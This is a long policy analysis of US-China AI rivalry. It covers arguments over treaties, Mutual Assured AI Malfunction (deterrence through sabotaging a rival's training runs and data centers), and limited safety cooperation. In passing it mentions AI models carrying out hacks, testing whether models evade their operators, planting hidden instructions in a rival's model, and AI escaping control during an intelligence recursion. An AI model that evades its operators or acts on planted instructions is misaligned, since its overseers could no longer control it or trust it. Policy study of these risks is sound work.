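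Opponents of an AI treaty cite China's recent behaviour as evidence that it would cheat. The US government has accused Chinese companies of "systematic" *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one to acquire much of its ability cheaply. Bessent has said that Washington could impose sanctions over this "theft", according to International Business Times' *American AI Companies Have Accused Chinese Counterparts Of Stealing* (2026). The accusation is weak evidence about treaties, because China had signed nothing that forbade distillation. China's earlier conduct in the South China Sea is more relevant. At the White House in September 2015, Xi said that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands, and China later put missiles there. Satellites exposed the missiles, but China did not remove them. Opponents can fairly ask what the United States would do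 after catching China breaking an AI treaty.

One argument against limits applies even if neither country cheats. Suppose both countries agree not to train any model above a certain level, and both keep their word. The country already near that level would have to stop, while the one behind could keep improving until it caught up. People who think the US lead keeps the peace would consider this a serious loss, and better inspections would not prevent it.

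### Which premise carries the most weight

The case against limits depends little on the claim that China cannot be relied on, though that claim gets the most attention. The United States signed arms control treaties with a Soviet government it did not trust, and used satellites and inspectors to check compliance. Even if similar verification worked for AI, a person who believed "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" would still refuse to sign, because a treaty would mean accepting a tie.

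Removing the claim that AI will decide military power weakens the argument much more. If AI is one important military technology among several, a country can recover from being a little behind for a year. It could risk an agreement, watch what the other side did, and leave if it was cheated. The rest of the argument therefore depends on the belief that a lead in AI is worth more than almost anything the United States could get by giving it up.

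This belief is partly a forecast, and it assumes, though its holders seldom say so, that whoever builds the most powerful AI will be able to control it. Without that control, "winning" means little. The size of the lead and whether it can last also matter. Johnson notes that experts place the best Chinese models behind the best American ones, but that cheaper Chinese models can sometimes outperform stronger rivals because users can afford to run them for much longer on a task. If Chinese companies can use distillation to copy much of what each new American model can do, faster American progress also speeds up China. The administration's answer is to restrict what China can buy. In November Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that remote access had been "curtailed", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*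 (2026).

### Why the same officials are talking to Beijing

The administration proposed the incident channel and Bessent leads the American side of the dialogue, so it seems to be ignoring its own advice if negotiation does more harm than good. But *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC during the Beijing summit in May that it was "of utmost importance" to stay ahead of China, and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. In the same interview, according to AFP's *Bessent to CNBC* (2026), he said that Washington would draw on "US best practices, US values" and "then roll those out to the world". So in his view the United States gives up nothing by talking, because it writes the rules while it is ahead and others adopt them.

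The subject he chose for the talks fits this account. He wanted a protocol to keep non-state actors from getting powerful models, and neither government would lose any capability by agreeing to that. By November he was allowing for more, saying in his New York speech that progress in SI would make it necessary to manage new kinds of risk, according to ChinaTechNews.com.

Two days after that speech, at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, Bessent called Chinese models dangerous because "they don't have guardrails on". He said that Iranians had used a Chinese model to carry out the attack that switched off refrigerators in 150 French grocery stores, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Warns Of Dangers Of Chinese AI* (2026). *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that he had named that risk in June.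 Bessent is in effect treating the American lead as a safety policy. If Chinese models are the dangerous ones, the best defence is to have better models than China's, which can find and repair weak points before attackers reach them. Talks with Beijing are useful too on this view, as long as they don't slow American companies down.

Bessent gave no public evidence that a Chinese model was involved in the French attacks, and Chinese state media denied it. French authorities had blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard three days earlier. In *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* (Yin, 2026), Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University, called for technical analysis instead of political accusation. Even if Bessent was right, the attackers ruined the food while the United States held the lead that is supposed to be the best defence. American engineers can use better models to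 protect networks, but they cannot add safeguards to a model that a Chinese company has released. If missing safeguards are the problem, Washington has a reason to ask Beijing for more than a warning line.

Some sceptics would prefer no talks at all. After the Beijing summit, Semafor reported that they feared a dialogue could backfire, that even its supporters were wary of trusting China, and that the disagreement did not follow party lines. These sceptics are arguably more consistent than the administration. According to a Reuters report in Army Times (2026), Bessent counted the understanding he reported from Shenzhen, on human involvement in military decisions, among the trip's major achievements. Such an understanding is a limit on military AI, though a mild one if American commanders would keep a person involved anyway. So in practice the administration rejects limits that would shrink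 the lead but will consider others.

### Whether speed makes accidents more likely

American models caused the incidents that alarmed Washington in 2026, although Bessent attributes the danger to Chinese ones. Johnson describes Trump's September post as a defence of his policy after American commercial models had carried out a series of hacks. If the armed forces install each new model within a month of its release, they will have little time to check it for such behaviour, and some of their systems will help to choose targets.

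The White House had described this problem itself in the Action Plan, writing that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake. It recommended research to make models easier to understand and control. Less than six months later, Hegseth ordered faster deployment. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, an analysis from the National Defense University, notes that in Congress, both armed services committees put provisions into the 2026 defence bill for AI governance frameworks and for teams to oversee and assess models.

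Supporters of speed reply that delay also harms soldiers, who must fight with an old system while they wait for a perfect one. Hegseth expects to find flaws by giving systems to their users and collecting feedback "within days not years". This is a reasonable way to improve a planning tool or an office assistant. It is much less suitable for a system that could start a fight by mistake, because the first serious error may do the harm before anyone can fix the flaw.

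For civilian models, officials rely on the courts. Trump says the Justice Department will "rein things in" if necessary. Bessent told Congress that AI companies should not get the exemption from liability they were asking for, because "the best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable". Former president Barack Obama objected that this is "not how we treat airlines or drug companies or food companies", whose products regulators check in advance. Obama's argument is stronger where the harm could be very large, because a company cannot pay for a catastrophe after the fact. Liability also would not restrain the projects in Hegseth's memorandum, since American law largely bars claims over combat. However, the administration has been more cautious in practice than in its public statements. It set up voluntary testing of some frontier models in the summer, and Johnson reports that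 it has since reached a further, unpublished agreement with the leading companies on testing before release.

### Whether a lead provokes the rival

Chinese leaders can read Trump's posts, and if they too believe that whoever wins AI wins everything, they cannot accept second place. Each American gain then gives them a reason to spend more and take more risks. American officials react the same way to the prospect of a Chinese lead. *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reports such concerns from Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks of Indiana. Beijing would struggle to see Hegseth's plan to replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure" as defensive.

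Those who want the United States to keep its lead answer that China would race regardless of what the United States did. They say restraint would earn no goodwill and would leave Americans weaker when the competition reached its most critical point. Events in 2026 give them some support, since Beijing agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel while it was behind, and Bessent would say it agreed for that reason.

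That evidence comes from a period when China could still hope to catch up. A government that expects to do so in a year or two can be patient. If Beijing became convinced that the gap would soon be permanent, it would have much less to lose by interfering with American projects while it still could. The danger is greatest if Bessent is right that nothing else would matter, because Beijing would then have the strongest reason to stop the United States from winning.

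## The case for deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a strategy that starts from the danger that a country losing the AI race will sabotage the winner. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that states will respond to any aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, and that this prospect can deter anyone from making one. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). They use "superintelligence" in the researchers' sense, not the Trump administration's.

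### Why a rival would not sit still

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that if one state gets close to superintelligence, a rival state will try to disable the project because it sees a threat to its survival. If the leading state loses control of the system, the system may endanger everyone, and if it keeps control, it may soon be able to disarm the rival. Part of the argument's appeal is that people can accept it whether or not they think anyone could control a superintelligence.

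A state that sees a rival pulling ahead in AI cannot count on catching up later. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers and design their own successors. A state that started one might turn a lead of a few months into one that no rival could close. Promises to use the result peacefully would not reassure its rivals, because they could not enforce those promises afterwards. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, considers a partial remedy, in which the United States would train its models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that Washington would restrict itself that much.

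It is less clear that superintelligence would defeat nuclear weapons. Delaney points out that a state can keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks, and that even a mostly successful attempt to disable an arsenal could leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If they are right, China could fall behind in AI and still deter an attack, so it would have much less reason to resort to sabotage. But governments also act on mistaken fears, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that even unjustified worries about a disarming attack could make states quick to strike in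 a crisis.

### The ladder, and the measures meant to steady it

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder. A state would begin by spying on its rival's AI developers. It could then covertly degrade a training run, openly launch cyberattacks on data centers, and then physically attack the data centers or their power supply. At the top, it would threaten assets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down.

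The three expect some of this to happen whatever anyone recommends, because intelligence services already spy on foreign AI projects and prepare ways to disrupt them. To make the standoff safer, they advise governments to say in advance which projects would provoke a response and what that response would be. They also advise building data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and accepting some inspection, which would help a rival tell a dangerous project from a data center that only runs a consumer chatbot.

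Proponents also recommend, surprisingly, that states avoid protecting their AI projects too well. If one side moved its data centers deep underground, the other might decide it had to strike before construction was finished. The United States and the Soviet Union followed similar reasoning when they agreed to limit their missile defenses.

Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy. Under *nonproliferation*, states would keep advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, who have no large data centers to threaten. This part resembles the protocol on non-state actors that Bessent wanted to discuss with Beijing. Under *competitiveness*, each state would use AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces.

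The three parts do not fit together easily. A state is allowed to compete hard but not to bid for a monopoly, and its rival has to judge which it is doing. Security that keeps a determined criminal group out of a laboratory also makes it harder for Chinese intelligence to enter. Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that a supporter of MAIM might adopt. An American president would probably find that policy very hard to defend to Congress.

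### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name suggests a close parallel with nuclear deterrence, but the two work in nearly opposite ways.

| Point | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What each side threatens | To devastate the attacker's country | To disable the rival's AI project |
| When it would act | After an attack begins | Before the project succeeds |
| How it knows that the other side has crossed a line | Sensors detect the missiles | Analysts must judge what an AI project can do |
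| What has to survive | Enough weapons to retaliate | Each side's ability to sabotage the other |
| What a strike achieves | Punishment that no attacker could accept | A delay of uncertain length |

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the nuclear side of this comparison into a formula. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) asks how large the prize from a successful first strike, V, would have to be before attacking was as attractive as waiting:

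V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the cost of mounting the attack. If D is 100 and I is 1, the prize must be worth 102 to justify a strike with an even chance of success, about as much as the damage risked. If the chance is one in ten, the prize must be worth 910. Submarines and mobile launchers keep π low, so each side can wait rather than strike first.

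A state that loses a race to superintelligence might have no effective response left, because the winner could dominate it in every field. It would therefore have to act before the race ended. Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to do so, but under their scheme states would lose the patience that helped both sides through nuclear crises. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes another response to the same pressure, in which a government rushes to deploy an unsafe system before its rival can deploy one. Threats of sabotage could increase the temptation to rush, since a project that finishes early is harder to sabotage.

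In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective, including a clear red line, visible attacks, and retaliation that is almost certain to succeed. They find that MAIM lacks most of these features and that the rest are doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard, because MAIM relies on preemption and therefore needs neither retaliation nor proof of who carried out an attack. If American developers expect a dangerous project to be sabotaged, they have a reason not to start it, even if they don't know who would sabotage it.

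This only partly answers the objection about attribution. Anonymous sabotage can make a project less attractive, but Washington would not learn from it what to stop doing or whom to negotiate with. Hendrycks and Khoja also compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China and the United States both have them, so the comparison is little help in judging whether either would dare to attack the other.

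### Whether anyone would see the line

A *red line* is a step that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja's clearest example is the intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems engineers the next generation of AI by itself. They say disruption is clearly justified if this is happening in a rival state.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates a halt to frontier AI development, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this line comes too late, because ordinary automated programming is close to a recursion and a recursion might be over before anyone had identified it. Drawing the line earlier is also difficult. A company that builds a better programming model also builds a better AI researcher, whether it means to or not, and developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do. They can also improve a model considerably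 after its main training has finished.

A state could therefore approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, which strategists call *salami slicing*. This may already be happening. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that AI coding agents now played a crucial role in AI engineering, which was arguably an early stage of the self-reinforcing process. Beijing would have to decide when Washington had gone too far, at some point between programmers using AI assistants and a laboratory running without human researchers.

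Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give a recursion months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They add that vague threats can work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Delaney similarly notes that nobody has defined exactly what a Russian drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would. These examples show that a threat can deter without a precise red line. But both involve an attack or an intrusion, which a government can usually recognise when it happens. A foreign government would have much less evidence of a training run inside a company's own building.

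Jason Ross Arnold developed this objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and photograph data centers, but better algorithms may matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than its American competitors. Work is also spread across many sites, including at least a dozen laboratories in the United States. A government might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and sabotage a project that posed no threat, or it might miss a new model design until it was too late.

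Arnold worries mainly about how each side would reason about the other's mistakes. If American officials think Beijing believes the United States is close to superintelligence, they will expect an attack and may decide to strike first. Chinese officials can follow the same reasoning. Espionage may not reassure either side, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal it too. But theft might reduce the danger in one respect. Wildeford and Delaney note that if China could copy American models, it would not fall far behind and would have less reason to attack the places where Americans build them.

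Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but they blame the race itself and say that MAIM's inspections and communication would help. They are partly right, because a frightened government would watch its rival nervously even if *Superintelligence Strategy* had never proposed MAIM. But an announced policy of sabotage gives each side another reason to hide its work, which makes mistakes more likely.

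### Whether sabotage would end the danger or delay it

Threatening sabotage deters a rival only if the sabotage would work, or the rival at least thinks it would, whereas the prospect of nuclear retaliation is enough to prevent an attack even if retaliating would solve nothing. Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed equipment in Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept going at a slower pace. Abecassis acknowledges that these games are a limited sample.

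Physical attack also has problems. Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the owner could rebuild a destroyed data center or move the training elsewhere.

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI is currently vulnerable to sabotage. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, hot buildings that are hard to put underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and the best chips come from a few fragile supply chains. Protecting all this would take money and time that a state in a race can hardly spare. Delaney adds that sabotage could succeed without destroying anything. If China planted hidden instructions in an American model, or merely claimed to have done so, American commanders might not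 dare to use it.

The critics are convincing that sabotage would not end a determined program, but it might not have to. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in April 2025, so an attack that delayed American developers by six months could have erased the lead. Delay is a stronger remedy in a close race than against a state that is years ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja also propose relying on MAIM for only some years, until governments can move to an arrangement they can verify.

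### Whether a state would dare, and whether the threat is stable

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, responded to the strategy within days of its publication in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argued that a credible threat might still fail to deter, because a state loses its program whether it stops voluntarily or an enemy destroys it, so it might as well continue and hope the program survives.

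Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would help even against a state like that. The racing state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions to the others. They could draw a better reply from their own proposal. The threat applies to especially dangerous methods, above all a recursion, so a state that gave up those methods could keep its data centers and most of the benefits of AI. It would then lose much less by stopping than by being attacked. This holds only if the rival can tell permitted work from forbidden work, which is again the problem of observation.

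Rehman and colleagues were most concerned about stability. Mazarr's later essay quotes their warning that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also called threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that threatening to stop it is self-defence. Each government would surely claim to be the one defending itself, so the argument is unlikely to calm either of them during a crisis.

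Any attacker also has to consider how its target might respond. The first Trump administration said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless from outside. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a government might take a similar risk if it could see an intelligence explosion under way. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would be a likely occasion for taking such a risk.

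Delaney has put numbers on these doubts, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

- 70% that China will expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless.
- 60% that, if so, it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months.
- 60% that, if it does, the United States will back down instead of risking a world war.

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that the dynamic slows AI development by six months or more. The estimates are one analyst's judgment, but based on them, it seems unwise to rely on MAIM for safety, or for American planners to ignore it.

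### Resilience as an alternative

Two of the RAND critics have since proposed strategies that rely on protecting data centers. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Each would also improve its intelligence gathering, keep investing so that it does not fall decisively behind, and disperse and harden its AI infrastructure. Mazarr thinks this is closer to the real lesson of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes deterring AI-fuelled conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient.

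These proposals make sense if superintelligence arrives slowly. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one country control over the other. Hendrycks and Khoja expect something more sudden, and warn that an opaque, heavily protected race would cause panic. If they are right about the speed, a government that had promised not to interfere might have to let its rival win.

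Resilience also has a weakness that does not depend on speed. A data center that can survive a foreign attack would make it harder for another country to stop an AI project whose builders were losing control of it. The RAND proposals deal well with the fear of war, but less well with the fear that an accident in one country could endanger the other.

### Whether deterrence replaces talks with Beijing

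Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, but that more stable forms include verification and enforcement. In the minimal form, each government spies on the other, prepares to sabotage the other's AI projects, and relies on the other to notice the threat. Almost every measure that would make this safer needs Beijing's agreement, or at least its understanding. Washington can announce a red line alone, but it cannot know how Chinese officials have understood it without asking them. It would also be foolish for Washington to leave its data centers exposed while China buried its own.

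The two governments would even have to negotiate vocabulary. The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI of every kind, so a Chinese warning against an American bid for "superintelligence" would, in that sense of the word, be a threat against all American AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because the threat depends on a red line that the state cannot monitor without inspections. A government could avoid this problem by threatening things unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would look like blackmail. Abecassis prefers earlier red lines that are easier to see, such as the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Lines that early would restrict AI development in general, and it is hard to see how two nuclear powers could agree on them without something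 close to a treaty.

*US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* presents the instability of mutual sabotage as a reason for Trump and Xi to sign a treaty. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo proposes making vulnerability to sabotage part of a deal. The United States might build new data centers in Mongolia and China might build them in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without bloodshed if the deal collapsed. Delaney, who is more doubtful that MAIM will emerge, also thinks it would need verification to last, since each side would otherwise be tempted to break out in secret.

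Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments will not accept inspections without a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage could give them one. They call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". Deterrence could plausibly lead two rivals to start talking, but it is a less convincing reason to postpone talks, because a mistaken attack is most likely before any red lines exist.

Neither government is known to have adopted the doctrine. Mazarr wrote in 2026 that neither seemed to be thinking this way: American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. As Wildeford and Delaney observe, accepting MAIM would also require the Trump administration to lock in the current balance of power, and critics at home could call it surrender to blackmail.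 A president who believes that whoever wins AI wins everything is unlikely to leave American data centers open to Chinese attack.

Some American experts want nearly the opposite kind of deterrence. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) reports on a consultation with more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society. Their top priority was a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging American AI. If Washington adopted such a strategy and it succeeded, Beijing could no longer make the threat on which MAIM depends.

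Either government may be preparing sabotage in secret, which could undermine the planned incident channel. If Chinese agents had covertly damaged an American model, Washington might report the damage through the channel as an accident, and Beijing would have to confess or lie. If American officials caught Beijing lying once, they would have little reason to believe its next warning, even if it was true.

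## The case for limited cooperation without a treaty

Supporters of limited cooperation think Washington and Beijing can make AI less dangerous while still competing over it. They want the two governments to warn each other of accidents, compare ways of testing models, and keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. Neither country would have to slow down or threaten the other's data centers. The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 follow this approach, so criticism of it now applies to actual policy.

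### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington research organisation, calls this approach "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). Each government tests models and restrains its own companies because it fears the consequences of not doing so, whatever the other government does. The most important decisions are therefore domestic. Through talks, each side can learn to build safer systems, which reduces the chance of an accident that spreads across borders, and can find out what precautions the other is taking. Sheehan argues that without that information, leaders will assume the other side has abandoned caution to win.

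None of this requires the Americans to trust Chinese officials who say that they take a risk "very seriously". Over a long conversation, it usually becomes clear whether the other side has done any work on the problem. For example, an engineer who has tested whether models try to evade their operators can explain where the tests went wrong, which an official with a page of talking points cannot do. Sheehan describes the result as confidence in the other side's understanding rather than its intentions. Sheehan concedes that understanding does not guarantee action, since a government can understand a danger and still choose to take the risk, and would also assess the other side's interests closely.

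Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander adopted the same framework in a Brookings commentary in July. They want technical experts from government agencies to meet regularly, but they insist that these meetings should not be negotiations and that neither side should adopt a test or safeguard only because the other promises to do the same. Their model is the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. They argue that each government already thought it wise to keep humans in control, so the two sides negotiated only when and where to say so.

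MacCarthy and Schonander reject two more ambitious plans because they think both ask too much of governments that have barely begun to talk. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo wants a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander would still let either side call the other between meetings if something urgent happened.

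### Which knowledge is worth sharing

Sheehan would like the two countries to share ways of testing for dangerous new abilities, such as designing a novel pathogen. Because such tests can reveal how to build those abilities, Sheehan favours sharing techniques that add much more safety than capability. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, Americans would probably want even an adversary to use it.

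The example needs one more quantity before an official could apply it, which is how much each kind of change matters. Suppose that "25% safer" means a quarter less harm from accidents. Let A be the harm that Washington expects Chinese AI accidents to do to Americans, and B the harm it expects from each 1% that Chinese models gain in capability. Sharing the technique then pays if

0.25A > 2B, or A > 8B.

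Many techniques will pass for an official who worries mainly about accidents, but an official who believes that whoever wins AI wins everything will set B so high that hardly any do. Two Americans could therefore agree on all the technical facts about a safety method and still disagree about whether to show it to China. In practice they would also disagree about the facts, because nobody can yet measure safety to the nearest 25%.

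Where a technical exchange looks too risky, Sheehan suggests discussing general approaches to testing instead. Sheehan also thinks Americans could learn from how China regulates AI, but does not want them to copy the system, which began as a way to control information. It requires models to be registered and tested, and experts from industry, government and universities write its technical standards together. Chinese regulators have used it to require labels on AI-generated content and to set strict rules for companion chatbots.

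### Terrorists and criminals as a common enemy

Dangerous users who work for neither government are the easiest subject for rivals to discuss, because limits on a terrorist group do not constrain either country's military. Kyle Chan makes three proposals on this in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a 2026 set of essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue.

Chan first proposes common safety guidelines for released models, covering which cyber, chemical and biological requests they should refuse. The guidelines are meant to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker refused by one country's models uses the other's instead. Chan also wants the two governments to share information about people who have tried to misuse models, including examples of their prompts and patterns of behaviour. Finally, Chan proposes emergency lines so that each side can ask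 whether an attack really came from where it seemed to. A criminal group could disguise an attack on an American bank as a Chinese operation, and a quick conversation might stop Washington from retaliating against the wrong party.

The guidelines have an obvious weakness in that almost all Chinese models are open, as MacCarthy and Schonander note, so users can download and change them without the developer's knowledge. A shared rule about refusals would work for a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers, but much less well for a model on a criminal's computer. MacCarthy and Schonander would therefore add the security of open models to the agenda as an unsolved technical problem, without pressing China to stop releasing them. Sharing information on attackers is also difficult. American officials would be foolish to tell Beijing what they knew about a hacking group if they suspected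 it worked for Chinese intelligence.

Three other participants replied to Chan in the Brookings collection. Michael O'Hanlon supports the proposals but doubts they are enough, because laboratories and computers lack the large physical footprint that helps inspectors find nuclear weapons work. Qi Haotian thinks cooperation is feasible if it deals with specific high-risk uses, grows in small steps and does not hold back economic development. Zheng Lefeng argues that two countries cannot solve the problem alone. Governments could keep nuclear weapons from terrorists partly by controlling scarce materials, whereas AI is cheap, easy to copy and already in commercial use everywhere. Zheng's point is strong for models that are already public. But a few American and Chinese companies build the newest and most dangerous models, so an agreement between the two governments would still cover most of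 them.

### What unofficial talks have produced

The essays came out of the longest-running Track 2 dialogue on the subject. Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held 14 rounds since October 2019, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. They have also published three reports on AI terminology. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* says such dialogues helped prepare the official 2024 meeting in Geneva.

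Unofficial contacts have also continued when official ones did not. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) finds that joint research on AI governance intensified under the second Trump administration, while cooperation on policy broke down. This supports Sheehan's view that the two countries can keep up some useful contact in bad times, but it is weaker evidence that the contact changes what governments do. The Geneva talks lapsed after one round, and after the experts' three reports on vocabulary, the White House chose a new name for the technology, one that the Chinese government does not use.

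One reason for the limited influence is that the people who test models for the American government have mostly not engaged with China's AI safety community. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* observed in July that US officials, including those from CAISI, had not engaged seriously with it, even at international meetings that both attended.

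### The gap between expertise and authority

The most serious practical objection to limited cooperation comes from Asia Society's paper, which argues that in both countries the power to decide lies with people who lack the means to evaluate a model, rather than with those who know most about testing frontier models. Mistrust still matters on this account, but even two leaders who wanted to cooperate would have trouble doing so.

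| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models | CAISI; national security agencies for cyber; the Energy Department's laboratories for nuclear risks | Several institutes, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Permit or stop a release | No agency has a general power to do this | The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) registers and assesses public AI services |
| Lead the bilateral talks | The Treasury | Vice Premier He Lifeng, with the Ministry of Commerce |
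| Conduct wider AI diplomacy | The State Department | The Foreign Ministry |

CAISI has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate advanced models, but it cannot compel a company to submit one or stop a release. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly.

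The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 gave the security agencies a larger role. They are to work with CAISI to develop a classified test of cyber abilities, which determines whether a system counts as a "covered frontier model". The order encourages, but does not require, developers to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release. Asia Society expects the National Security Agency (NSA), which both attacks and defends computer networks, to insist on a major role in assessing these models. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director helped draft the order and has also tried to take the lead.

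These choices make sense domestically but make cooperation with China harder. The NSA knows a lot about AI, but few Chinese officials would discuss their models' weaknesses with an agency that spies on them. If the test that defines a dangerous model is classified, American negotiators cannot show it to their counterparts or easily propose it as a common threshold. The order also focuses on cyber risks, which Asia Society considers especially sensitive because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure.

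Cooperation might be easier to start on nuclear and biological risks, since neither government wants others to be able to make nuclear or biological weapons. In the US, the Department of Energy has the relevant expertise. Since April 2024, its National Nuclear Security Administration and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to see whether they could help with nuclear or radiological weapons. However, the Treasury leads the talks, and Bessent has only a small staff to coordinate the other agencies. The State Department has a bureau for arms control and strategic stability, but Asia Society doubts that an arms control framework would suit a technology with such large commercial interests.

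In June the US government also used export control law to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and the company withdrew the model altogether until officials relented, according to Brookings. The government can therefore interrupt a release without a settled process if senior officials are alarmed enough, but Chinese negotiators would have had difficulty finding out in advance which office would do it, or on what evidence.

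Beijing has a stronger regulator but no obvious counterpart to CAISI. Developers need a security assessment from CAC before offering a generative AI service to the public, but CAC's authority centres on online information and data. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of existing bodies rather than a national safety institute, and it does no testing itself. Some of its members are capable. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, has published a framework for managing frontier risks, and Asia Society recommends that American officials get to know such groups. Another capable member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make its participation awkward.

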